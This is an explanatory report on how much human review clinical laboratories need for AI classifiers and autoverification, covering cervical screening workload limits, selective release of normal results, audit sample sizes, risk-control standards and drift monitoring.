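The narrower view made it harder to spot slides that were unsuitable for diagnosis, for example because they held too few cells. Of 58 such slides, manual readers caught 17 and assisted readers caught 8. A follow-up study found that the methods readers had used to judge suitability were inconsistent, and Hologic now recommends counting cells in a set number of fields.

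Newer software uses machine learning to select areas of interest. FDA's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* covers one such system, in which an algorithm chooses these areas from a digital image of the slide. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* presents Genius as an AI upgrade of the ThinPrep imager. The studies of screening speed below used the older imagers. Their findings about tired or hurried readers probably apply to Genius too, but the studies did not test it.

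### How US rules limit a day's slides

Federal rules allow a cytotechnologist to read at most 100 slides a day without assistance, over at least eight hours. Gagnon (2012) explains in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* that the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each person based on their performance and reassess it every six months. Gutierrez (2016) notes in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the FDA, that the 100-slide figure came from expert consensus.

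Assisted screening at first had higher limits. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA allowed 200 slides a day with the ThinPrep imager in 2003 and 170 with FocalPoint in 2008. Laboratories counted slides inconsistently, so in 2010 the agency issued a common counting method, under which the weighted total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day.

| How the cytotechnologist reads the slide | Counts as | Time this implies |
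|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

If a share *f* of assisted slides needs a full reading, each slide counts as 0.5 + *f* on average, and the cap allows 100 / (0.5 + *f*) slides a day. That is about 143 slides if a fifth are read in full and 200 if none are. At 200 slides a day, the reader has 2.4 minutes per slide, or about six and a half seconds per field, including the time to read the history and enter the result.

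The original trial is a weak basis for such speeds. Gutierrez notes that the trial did not record how long each slide took. Its fastest rate, 320 slides a day, came from scaling up the best day of a cytotechnologist who screened for only 4.2 hours a day on average.

New York has used a lower cap of 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 with state approval, according to the Wadsworth Center. The center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), which contains proposed revisions, also lists a requirement to assess people new to an assisted device every three months in their first year, twice as often as other screeners.

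### What happens when screeners speed up

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of screening speed at PA Labs. Three cytotechnologists read 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep imager over eight weeks, with no clerical checks or other duties. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, then towards a target about 15 percent above that pace for two weeks. Colleagues outside the study rescreened every slide.

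| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The direction is consistent, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rise in missed slides from 11 to 21 is not statistically significant at the conventional level (P = 0.08). It becomes significant only if the misses are tripled, on the assumption that rescreening finds about 30 percent of them. The counts of abnormal slides in the fastest phase are also inconsistent. The three individual counts add up to 267 (8.6 percent of the slides in that phase), while the combined table gives 300 (9.7 percent).

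The three screeners averaged about 66 weighted slides a day at their usual pace and 83 at their fastest, by the counting method the FDA issued later. A laboratory could legally have run at the faster pace, because 83 is within the federal limit even when that limit is scaled down to about 84 for the 6.7 hours a day they spent screening.

In interviews afterwards, the three cytotechnologists said they had kept up at the faster paces by no longer checking beyond the selected fields and by letting subtle changes pass that would normally have made them read the whole slide. Two also used a timer. The cytotechnologists had no time to show difficult cases to colleagues, and sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three found the usual pace comfortable but thought the faster ones were unsustainable.

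Elsheikh (2015) reports that a parallel study of three cytotechnologists using FocalPoint had similar findings. He describes the rise in misses as significant in both studies, but the main figure in his 2010 paper does not support this. He also summarises a review of ThinPrep imager studies, which found that the imager consistently helped people find more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but that the benefit disappeared above 103. These are counts of actual slides, because the workload studies counted each slide as one (Elsheikh, 2012).

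According to Elsheikh's 2015 article, most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the imager had selected, but the person reviewing the field had not recognised them. This is the most troubling finding in the cervical literature for full review, because most of the failures occurred at the step that is supposed to provide the safeguard.

An American Society of Cytopathology task force recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 weighted slides per person per day, with at most seven hours of screening. It also recommended that staff read at least 15 percent of assisted slides in full, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. This minimum counteracts an incentive in the counting method to avoid full review. Going on to read a whole slide uses as much of the allowance as reading only the selected fields on two more slides, so a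 cytotechnologist close to a target has a reason not to look further.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need enough time, and the PA Labs study suggests that the legal maximum number of slides is a poor guide to how much. Hologic itself warns laboratories never to treat the maximum as a productivity target. Gutierrez suggested weighting slides by how long each cytotechnologist had recently taken to read them. That would allow for differences in natural speed, but unless the laboratory also monitored accuracy, anyone who rushed would be allowed to read more slides.

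The reviewer also needs access to the original specimen, because a device may fail to photograph the cells that matter for the diagnosis. Someone reading a ThinPrep slide can examine any part of it under the microscope. A technologist verifying DC-1 images from another site doesn't have the smear, so if the images look inconsistent with the cell count, a colleague who does have it needs to examine it under a microscope.

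Disagreeing with the system should take a reviewer little more effort than agreeing with it. On a blood-cell analyser, changing a label takes little work. In cervical screening, marking a field takes one key press but commits the reader to about 120 more fields, so the laboratory has to schedule time for those readings. Staff also need time to consult each other, which the PA Labs cytotechnologists lost as they sped up.

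Finally, the laboratory should record what the software proposed as well as what the person reported. The federal documentation rule for cytotechnologists covers only the interpretation, so a laboratory that records nothing more cannot tell how often reviewers changed the software's answer. Gitau wants laboratories to use such records to find patterns of error and improve the model. If technologists often change "lymphocyte" to "blast", for example, the classifier has a problem that the developer should know about. However, a correction log contains only the errors that someone caught. US cytology laboratories partly address this by having a second person rescreen at least 10 percent of negative cases.

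### When confirmation becomes routine

Even a reviewer with all of this may stop checking carefully after agreeing with the software several thousand times. The DC-1 can block the signature until the operator has verified every cell, but it cannot detect whether the operator examined them. Automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the tool seems authoritative. Gitau, who wants a person in the loop, finds all three conditions in haematology. Laboratories often buy these tools because they lack experts, so the technologists with the most output to confirm may have the least time to check it.

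Defenders of full review reply that laboratories can limit workloads and developers can design screens that require a judgment from the user. The cervical evidence gives some support for limiting workloads, since the same three people seem to have missed fewer abnormalities when they had more time. But slower reading also reduces the savings that make assisted screening attractive, which the MAVARIC trial in England examined among other things.

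The second half of the argument has less support. Gitau argues for particular interface features without testing them, and only experiments that give people incorrect suggestions can show whether such features work. The federal daily workload cap applies to cytology, so a laboratory that wanted similar protection for technologists reviewing blood-cell images would have to set its own limit.

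## The case for reviewing only uncertain and abnormal results

Medical laboratories already release many results that no person has looked at. In 2022, software at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing released the results for about three quarters of the thyroid specimens it handled, and technologists dealt with the rest. Supporters of selective review want laboratories to release the clearest outputs of an image classifier without human review too, and spend the time saved on harder cases.

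### How autoverification rules work

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe the Beijing system, which uses fixed rules and no machine learning. It covers TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and the total and free forms of the thyroid hormones T3 and T4. The software holds a result for a technologist if any of these checks fails:

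- Quality control. Staff regularly measure control samples, and the software holds patients' results if those measurements become unstable.
- Instrument flags. Twelve analyser warnings cover problems such as clots, bubbles and too little sample.
- Range limits. The original limits took in 99 percent of the hospital's own past results, which for TSH meant 0.151 to 8.456 μIU/mL. A mildly abnormal result can therefore go out unread.
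- Delta check. The software compares the result with the patient's previous one, if that is no more than 60 days old.
- Logic. Ten rules catch combinations of hormone levels that make little physiological sense.

The delta check needs a limit that separates a real change from ordinary variation. Gao and colleagues used the reference change value (RCV):

RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the percentage variation of the measurement itself, and CV_I is the normal variation within one person. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the √2 allows for variation in both results. For TSH, the two variations are 7.1 and 21.2 percent, so the limit is about 62 percent. A rise from 2.0 to 3.0 passes, but a rise to 3.5 goes to a technologist. Free T4 varies less, so its limit is about 29 percent.

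Delta checks don't work for new patients, who have no previous result. In the final version of the system, range limits accounted for 70 percent of held results and delta checks for 26 percent. The logic rules accounted for only 0.4 percent, but these were the cases most likely to involve interference with the test or a rare disorder.

The hospital tested the rules in stages. It first ran 503 simulated cases, and the software released the 196 normal ones and held the other 307. In a five-day trial on real specimens, the software released 4,540 of 5,913. Two senior technologists checked a random 151 of those and found none that it should have held. Over the next three months of routine use, the software released 75.2 percent of 57,488 specimens. Staff then found that some range limits were too tight. Adjusting them raised the share released to 77.8 percent, and the median time to a result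 fell from 122 to 89 minutes. Two of the people who wrote the paper work for Siemens, which supplied the analysers and the software that ran the rules.

Human verification is also imperfect. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026) describes it as subjective and heavily dependent on experience, whereas a rule gives the same answer at any time of day.

Still, autoverification only partly supports releasing an image classifier's results without review. An analyser measures TSH chemically, and the software checks whether the number is plausible enough to send. A cell or tissue classifier produces the finding itself, so if it is wrong, there may be no separate measurement to contradict it.

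### Machine-learning versions

In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) tested machine learning in place of fixed rules on 63,201 blood counts from one Thai hospital. They classed a count as needing review if its record showed immature or atypical white cells, platelet clumps or clotting, or if the analyser's differential disagreed too much with a manual one. About 31 percent of the counts met that definition.

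They trained three kinds of model on 80 percent of the counts and tested them on the other 12,641. The best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Sensitivity in the table refers to the counts that needed review. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Hospital's rules | XGBoost, 95% target | XGBoost, 97.5% target |
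|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 45.5% | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Counts released | about 4,400 | about 7,300 | about 6,100 |
| Released but needing review | about 430 | about 190 | about 100 |

At both settings, the model released more counts than the rules did, but fewer that needed review. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, though. The hospital's rules also hold counts with a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) below 36 percent, which was not a reason for review under the study's definition. The model's sensitivities also match their targets almost exactly, which suggests that the thresholds were tuned on the same counts used to test the model.

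Some misses also matter more than others. Most of the counts needing review had a differential too far from the manual one, and only 358 of the 63,201 had blasts. Readers cannot tell from a sensitivity of 95 percent how many of the missed counts were possible leukaemias. The model had no delta check, and all the data came from one hospital in one year.

Earlier work in biochemistry reported larger reductions in workload. MLO's *Precision partners* (2025) cites a system that Wang and colleagues built at a Chinese hospital, which held back 80 percent fewer reports than fixed rules did. Holding back fewer reports saves work, but it is evidence of safety only if someone has also checked the extra reports that were released.

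### Cervical slides that nobody reads

In the 1990s the American company NeoPath asked the FDA to let its AutoPap system set aside some cervical smears without a human reading them. The agency's advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and NeoPath later submitted prospective data from about 31,500 slides. The panel then voted eight to none to recommend approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* puts the study at more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and reports fewer false negatives and false positives than under existing practice.

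AutoPap's approval statement of 5 May 1998, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, set two limits. Of the slides it successfully processed, AutoPap could identify up to 25 percent as "requiring no further review" and had to select at least 15 percent for a second manual review. The approval covered only conventional smears and excluded slides that the laboratory had designated "high risk". The FDA later extended it, with the same percentages, to slides made by the AutoCyte Prep method, according to a record on PubAnnotation.

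AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, was one of two systems in the MAVARIC trial in Greater Manchester, which enrolled about 73,000 women between 2006 and 2009. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), in *MAVARIC*, found that FocalPoint marked 22 percent of slides as needing no further review. Staff also read the slides manually, so the researchers could check how much disease would have been missed if the marked slides had gone unread. Those slides held 3.1 percent of the detected cases of moderate or worse precancerous change, compared with around 22 percent if FocalPoint had picked slides at random. These figures exclude disease that every reading missed.

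Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation-assisted reading, which was 8 percent less sensitive than manual reading in their trial. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormality to a reader who did not recognise it. They nevertheless judged the unread category very reliable, and England's screening programme later approved it, according to LabMedica's *automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*.

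Newer software does not automatically receive this permission. The FDA's published record for the Genius cervical system describes an algorithm that assists people who review the images, so this modern machine-learning tool has a narrower role than a device from 1998.

### Culture plates with no growth

Culture-plate readers are the more recent precedent. Innolitics' *APAS Independence with Urine Analysis Module* reproduces the FDA's 2019 decision summary for one of them. The formal indications require a trained microbiologist to review every urine plate that the system identifies as positive for growth, but do not mention negative plates. The description of how the device works states that plates with no growth "may be discarded without further review".

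That wording is about plates. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *AI-enabled IVD culture plate imaging, reading and reporting*, a distributor's page, goes further and advertises automatic release of negative results. Discarding a plate is separate from issuing a report, and the laboratory's own release rules have to cover the report.

The system's threshold is very cautious because it calls a plate negative only when it finds no colonies. A microbiologist therefore decides whether any growth matters. Staff spread one microlitre of urine on each of two plates, so a single colony represents about 1,000 bacteria per millilitre. At 10,000 per millilitre or more, the system calls the plate positive. At 1,000 per millilitre, it calls the plate positive if the colony looks like a significant organism and otherwise marks the plate for review.

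The FDA's summary also lists the system's limitations. The manufacturer had not evaluated it on urine from pregnant women, patients with weakened immune systems or suspected complicated infections. Slow-growing bacteria may not show up within the 18 to 22 hours of incubation. A laboratory can program the system to send particular plates to a person regardless of growth, or to change "negative" to "review" when another test, such as microscopy, suggests infection.

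The main accuracy figures come from an earlier model. According to Innolitics' *APAS Compact with Urine Analysis Module*, three microbiologists who could not see the system's answers judged plates from 9,224 urine samples at three sites. The system detected growth on 99.0 percent of the blood-agar plates that had it and 99.5 percent of the MacConkey plates (a second growth medium). The manufacturer compared the 2019 model with the earlier one on 350 samples. A later version that screens for the resistant bacterium MRSA follows a similar scheme. Innolitics says a microbiologist must review both the presumptive MRSA plates and those with other growth.

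### Calibration, thresholds and abstention

"No colonies" is an unusually simple cut-off. Most image classifiers give a confidence score, and the laboratory or developer must choose the score above which the system may release a result. Below that score, the system abstains and a person reviews the case.

Calibration lets a laboratory estimate how many errors a threshold will let through. If a well-calibrated model releases 600 specimens as normal with an average confidence of 99.5 percent, about 3 will be abnormal. To check calibration, developers group test cases by score and compare each group's score with the share the model got right. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but sends more results to staff for review. In the Thai study, moving from the 95 to the 97.5 percent setting released about 1,190 fewer counts, including about 97 bad ones, so staff would review roughly 12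 extra counts for each bad one caught.

Confidence scores are less reliable than they look. Gitau mentions overconfidence, and Jia and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure confidence. The simplest method uses the probability that the network assigns to its preferred answer. Correct answers tend to score higher than wrong answers or answers about unfamiliar images, but there can be many exceptions.

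A confident error escapes review because the model abstains only when its confidence score is low. Suppose a model scores 10,000 slides at 0.99 and gets 9,900 right, which is perfect calibration. If 20 of those slides show a rare disease that was missing from its training data, all 20 can be among the 100 errors. Calibration would be the same if the model had classified those 20 correctly and made all 100 errors on other slides. Even raising the threshold to 0.99 would not send the 20 slides to a reviewer, whereas under full review a person would have had a chance to notice the errors.

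### A comparison with full review

An invented example shows what selective review has to achieve. Of 1,000 specimens, 100 are abnormal. The tool releases 600 as negative, including 3 abnormal ones, and people read the other 400. They detect 95 percent of the abnormal specimens they see, whether they read all 1,000 or only those 400.

| | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens people read | 1,000 | 400 |
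| Abnormal specimens among them | 100 | 97 |
| Abnormal specimens detected | 95 | about 92 |
| Missed by a reader | 5 | about 5 |
| Released unread | 0 | 3 |

Of 100 abnormal specimens, selective review misses about 8 and full review misses 5. To match full review, readers would have to detect 95 of the 97 they see, or about 98 percent. If readers detect a share *r* under full review and the tool wrongly releases a share *m* of the abnormal specimens, they need to detect *r* / (1 − *m*) of the abnormal specimens they still see. With the same tool, readers who detect 80 percent under full review would need only about 82.5 percent. Readers who detect more than 97 percent under full review cannot make up the difference, because they never see 3 of the 100.

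The case for selective review depends on whether people read specimens better when they have fewer to read. With the same staff hours, they would have two and a half times as long for each specimen. Abnormal specimens would also make up 24 percent of those they read instead of 10 percent, which might keep them more alert.

In the PA Labs study, the rate of missed slides was about three percentage points lower at the usual pace than at the fastest, with only about a third more time per slide. That is the size of gain needed in the example, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the study did not test selective review.

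A laboratory gets this benefit only if the readers keep the time they save. They may also save less time than it appears. Jia and colleagues point out that a system is likely to release the cases people deal with fastest, so releasing 60 percent of specimens would free less than 60 percent of the reading time.

### The argument for delegating some decisions

Jia and colleagues make the fullest argument for selective review. They argue that there is little evidence that clinicians perform better overall when an AI tool merely supports them, and some evidence that its suggestions can lead them towards a wrong diagnosis. Checking every output also adds a task for people who are already overworked. People and software make different kinds of error, so in principle a laboratory can gain by giving each the cases they handle best.

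Supporters of selective review cite a 2022 breast-screening study by Leibig and colleagues, in which software reported the mammograms it was confident were normal and sent the rest to radiologists. Compared with unaided radiologists, this improved sensitivity by 2.6 percent and specificity by 1.0 percent. Improving both is useful because one usually falls when the other rises. However, the study used past mammograms, and the software also warned radiologists when they passed over a lesion it was confident about, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to releasing results without review.

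Jia and colleagues think confidence alone is too crude a basis for releasing results. They would assign each case to the AI, a clinician, or both. The choice would also depend on the type of task, the patient's history, how serious a mistake would be, and the known weaknesses of the software and the people.

COBIx, the bowel-biopsy tool described earlier, is their worked example. About 30 to 40 percent of large-bowel biopsies are normal, so much of the work could be delegated. A biopsy skips pathologist review only if the software classifies it as normal with high confidence and the endoscopy was also normal. If the software classifies it as abnormal with high confidence, a pathologist reviews it alongside the software's finding. When the software's confidence is low, the pathologist reads the slide first and can then ask for the AI's opinion. Biopsies from transplant patients go straight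 to a pathologist because they could show graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body, and COBIx has not learned to recognise it.

The endoscopy is the best part of this design because it provides evidence independent of the slide, which can reveal errors made with high confidence. The urine-plate reader has a similar safeguard when microscopy overrides a negative plate. A classifier that uses only a blood smear lacks this protection unless the laboratory links it to the cell counter or the patient's record.

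Delegation also changes who takes the blame. Jia and colleagues worry that clinicians become "liability sinks", held responsible for AI errors they had no real means of judging. On the AI-only route, no clinician has approved the result, but Jia and colleagues concede that clinicians who audit released cases for the manufacturer could also become liability sinks.

The paper is a proposal and does not test the COBIx workflow on patients. Simon Graham and David Snead, who wrote it with six others, co-founded and own shares in Histofy, a pathology AI company. The paper claims that no device is approved for autonomous use, which is hard to reconcile with the terms on which the FDA allowed AutoPap and APAS to set specimens aside.

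### Rare diseases and errors nobody sees

The transplant rule works if the request form mentions the transplant. Laboratories often receive specimens with little history, and a disease that nobody suspects will not trigger an exclusion. Jia and colleagues give the example of spirochetosis, a bacterial infection of the bowel that leaves the tissue looking almost normal. If COBIx handled it badly, slides could be sent to a pathologist when a clinician suspected the disease, but unsuspected cases would stay on the AI-only route.

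Developers can also exclude the types of case they know their tool gets wrong. Studies of one prostate-cancer tool found that it performed poorly on particular variants, including foamy gland carcinoma, and a laboratory could try to route such cases to people. But the variant may be visible only on the slide, which nobody will have read when the case is routed.

Selective review produces no record of corrections for the cases released without review, whereas full review produces at least an incomplete one. If the tool calls a leukaemia normal, the laboratory may learn of the error only when the patient comes back ill, and perhaps not even then. The missing record can also hide drift, because a tool that has started to release more abnormal specimens looks like one that is saving more work.

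### How many released results to audit

The usual reply is to have people read a random sample of the released results. Simple probability gives the sample size. If a share *p* of released negatives is actually abnormal, the chance that an audit of *n* finds none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5 percent, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

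| Miss rate to rule out | Released negatives to audit, if none proves abnormal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The Beijing hospital checked 151 results and found no errors, which therefore rules out an error rate above about 2 percent. Nearly 90 of the 4,540 results released in the trial could still have been wrong. The check was a sensible first step, but it was too small to establish that errors are rare.

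In the 1,000-specimen example, 3 of the 600 released specimens are abnormal, a rate of 0.5 percent. An audit will usually find some abnormal specimens, and each one increases the number the laboratory must check. If the audit finds one, the laboratory needs a sample of about 950 to rule out a rate above 0.5 percent. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, an audit of 1,200 specimens would typically find about 6 abnormal ones and put the upper limit on the rate just under 1 percent.

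These calculations assume that the auditors recognise every abnormal specimen. If they catch 95 percent, the 598 rises to about 630. If they catch only 30 percent, as the PA Labs researchers assumed for rescreening, it rises to about 2,000. Auditors who know that nearly every specimen is normal may do worse than usual, so a laboratory would do better to mix the audited specimens, unmarked, into the ordinary reading queue. It should also spread them through the year so that older results don't hide the effect of a recent change in the tool.

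Random audits are poor at finding rare, serious errors. Blasts appeared in about 0.57 percent of the Thai blood counts. Suppose a laboratory with similar patients releases 58 percent of its counts and wants to be sure that the tool releases no more than 5 percent of the counts that contain blasts. It would have to audit about 6,000 released counts and find no blasts.

Checking for an abnormality that the laboratory already knows to look for takes less work. By the same formula, the laboratory could run 59 stored samples with confirmed blasts through the tool. If the tool held every one for review, the laboratory could rule out a miss rate above 5 percent for samples like those. However, someone has already recognised the blasts in the stored samples, so they may be easier than the cases the tool will process.

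## The case for relying on tool design and quality control more than on the reviewer

If a laboratory's stain has deteriorated, every blood smear made with it may come out too pale. A classifier trained on darker cells can then repeatedly misclassify cells, and a reviewer has to notice those errors while looking at the same pale smears. People who put design and quality control first want the laboratory to catch the bad stain before the classifier runs.

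A hypothetical example shows the appeal of automatic quality checks. Suppose pale stain makes the classifier miss blasts on 40 smears a year. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of those misses would leave 8. An automatic check that rejects 90 percent of pale slides would leave 4 before review, and the same reviewers would cut those to about 1. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 80 percent, since people also find pale cells harder to read.

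A reviewer may also know too little about the tool. In *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the pathologist Daniel Herman argues that it is unreasonable to expect an individual clinician to understand every way an AI tool can fail.

### Safe design, then protection, then instructions

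The IVDR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) puts safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The manufacturer must repeat this process throughout the product's life and allow for foreseeable misuse.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same order. The 2019 edition covers software and in vitro diagnostic devices (ISO, 2019). The British standards body BSI gives examples in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*. A syringe that nobody can use twice would be inherently safe against reuse. Covers, barriers and alarms are protective measures, which make harm less likely or less severe. A label warning against reuse is information for safety, and it works only if someone reads and obeys it.

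For the pale smears, a safe design would be a classifier trained on slides from many laboratories, so that ordinary differences in colour do not change its answer. A protective measure would be software that measures each slide's colour and rejects slides outside the range the developer tested. Information for safety would be a line in the manual about which stain to use.

The manufacturer must then confirm that each measure is in place, works and has not created a new risk. For example, staff might start overriding a colour check that rejects too many good slides. According to BSI, if the remaining risk is too high and further controls are impracticable, the manufacturer can weigh that risk against the benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must redesign the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

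Neither the regulation nor BSI's account gives human review its own place in this order. BSI classes instructions on what users must do to prevent harm as information for safety, so an instruction in the manual to check every cell would be a measure of last resort. The signature block on the DC-1, the blood-smear analyser described earlier, is closer to a protective measure, but it still depends on the technologist looking at the cells. The order binds manufacturers, so it doesn't determine how much review a laboratory should add.

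### Six hazards in a blood-smear classifier

The table applies this approach to a classifier that proposes cell types for a technologist to confirm. The controls are examples, and a given product may lack some of them.

| Hazard | Design control | Laboratory control | Left for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor stain | Software measures colour and focus, and rejects slides outside the tested range | Staff stain and check a control smear before the day's first patients | Notice cells that look wrong and ask for a new smear |
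| Unfamiliar scanner | Software runs only on scanner models and settings the developer has tested | Staff verify the tool on their own scanner, and again after a repair or replacement | Very little, if the images look normal |
| Rare cell type | Developer trains and tests on rare cells, makes the model abstain on unfamiliar ones and lists the gaps | Staff test the tool on stored rare cases, and send certain analyser flags to the microscope whatever the tool reports | Recognise the cell, if it is on the screen |
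| Wrong patient | Software reads the slide's barcode and rejects a slide without a matching order | Staff check labels and compare the result with the patient's earlier ones | Notice a result that does not fit the history |
| Silent software update | Software stays on one version until the laboratory accepts the next | Staff rerun stored images and record the version with every result | Almost nothing |
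| Network failure | Software holds an incomplete case and never reports a partial count | Staff follow a written procedure and practise manual counts | Read the smear under a microscope |

The IVDR requires manufacturers to reduce several of these risks, including specimen mix-ups and harmful interactions between the software and the IT around it. They must also limit the consequences of a single fault and state the software's minimum hardware, network and security requirements.

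The right-hand column is nearly empty for the scanner and the update because both may leave no visible trace. A technologist looking at one plausible image cannot tell that last week's software version would have labelled it differently. Review is also unlikely to catch a patient mix-up, since every cell label can be correct on a report that carries someone else's name. On the DC-1, removing the option to type an order number would eliminate typing errors, but it would be less convenient when a label is damaged.

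Bobbi Pritt, chair of clinical microbiology at Mayo Clinic, tells Allerton in *Is Your AI Tool Clinically Ready?* (2026) that AI is very useful for checking stains and flagging bubbles, folds and other artefacts before review. Of the hazards, rare cells are where the design is weakest and the reviewer matters most.

### Intended use and local verification

The laboratory's own work starts with a written statement of intended use. For this classifier, it might read: "Proposes white-cell types on smears from adults with a flagged blood count, using our stain and scanner, for a technologist to confirm." That would exclude newborns, bone marrow and the search for malaria parasites. Without such a statement, staff cannot tell which specimens belong in the test or when someone has started using the tool for a new purpose.

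Pritt begins with the problem the laboratory wants to solve. She then asks whether anyone has tested the tool on independent, representative data, whether the evidence is public, and how the tool performs with different scanners, monitors and laboratory systems. If the tool falls short, she regards it as a research tool. FDA clearance does not replace this work. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that CAP's AI committee is writing a guide advising laboratories to validate even FDA-approved tools rigorously.

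The number of specimens matters a great deal. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier flags 95 percent of smears that contain blasts. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, the laboratory needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* at 0.95, a margin of five percentage points requires about 73 smears with blasts, and a margin of three requires about 203. The formula is rough this close to 100 percent, and exact methods give somewhat larger numbers. If the laboratory tests only 20 such smears and the tool flags 19, the result matches the claimed 95 percent, but the true rate could be from about 75 to 99.9 percent.

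At the rate in the Thai study described earlier, a laboratory would need to go through about 12,900 blood counts to find 73 with blasts. Most laboratories would have to use stored smears, even though these may be easier than new ones. The test also needs normal smears, to measure false alarms, and deliberately chosen rare cells that a random sample would miss.

Checking the images is a separate task. Since February 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) have required laboratories that scan whole pathology slides to show that the image includes all the cells and tissue fragments visible on the glass. The director must approve this validation. For a blood smear, staff could compare the number of white cells the analyser photographs with the number they find under a microscope.

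A laboratory can then run the tool silently on routine work, without letting its output affect any report. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends doing this to find false alerts and unexpected workload, and to judge how much professional oversight the tool needs.

### Control slides and a worked drift chart

Laboratories could run daily controls on a classifier, as they do on other analysers. Three kinds would each cover more of the process than the one before:

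- Stored images go straight into the software. Any change in the output points to a change in the software.
- Staff rescan a permanent slide. If the stored images gave the usual output but this slide does not, the scanner is the likely cause.
- Staff make a fresh smear from a specimen they have already counted by hand. If only this control fails, they should suspect the stain.

Permanent control slides fade, so staff have to replace them and run the old and new ones side by side for a while. The slides also cannot reveal a change in the patients. If a hospital opens a leukaemia ward, its laboratory will receive kinds of cells that the classifier has rarely processed, even if the software, scanner and stain stay the same.

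A control chart can pick up some of this drift. A hypothetical laboratory reads 400 smears a week. Over several stable months, its technologists changed at least one white-cell label on 10 percent of smears. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The laboratory sets a warning line two standard deviations above the average, at 13 percent, and an action line three above it, at 14.5 percent. It investigates after one week above the action line, or after two weeks out of three above the warning line.

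| Week | Smears with a changed label | Share of 400 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10.3% | None |
| 2 | 37 | 9.3% | None |
| 3 | 43 | 10.8% | None |
| 4 | 53 | 13.3% | Watch |
| 5 | 55 | 13.8% | Investigate |
| 6 | 60 | 15.0% | Above the action line |

The two-week rule raises the alarm a week earlier than the action line alone. Small shifts can still go unnoticed for some time. If the true rate rose from 10 to 13 percent and stayed there, only about one week in six would cross the action line.

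The chart's data are the reviewers' corrections, which is a weakness if the laboratory wants to rely less on reviewers. A fall to 5 percent could mean that the classifier has improved or that the technologists have stopped checking. The laboratory should also chart figures that do not depend on the reviewers, such as the share of slides the software rejects. The gap between the classifier's white-cell percentages and the blood analyser's is especially useful, because the analyser measures the same blood by a different method. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, since a new ward can change the figures without any fault in the tool.

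A clinical informaticist in the 2025 interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* imagined something like a car's service manual for AI tools, with drift checks every three months. In the example above, a problem that began just after one check could affect more than 4,000 smears before the next.

### Outside testing, updates and withdrawal

Internal controls can contain the laboratory's mistakes. If staff have always mistaken a certain cell for a lymphocyte, the cell will also be mislabelled on their control slides. External proficiency testing can expose the error because another body has already assessed the specimens. It can also show that many laboratories using the same software fail on the same case, which no single laboratory could see.

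Quality assessment schemes that send test samples to laboratories are still largely a proposal for AI, and choosing what to send is harder for a classifier than for a potassium test. Digital images are easy to send to every laboratory, but they don't test each laboratory's stain and scanner, and some analysers may not accept them. Glass smears test the whole process, but two smears from the same tube never contain identical cells.

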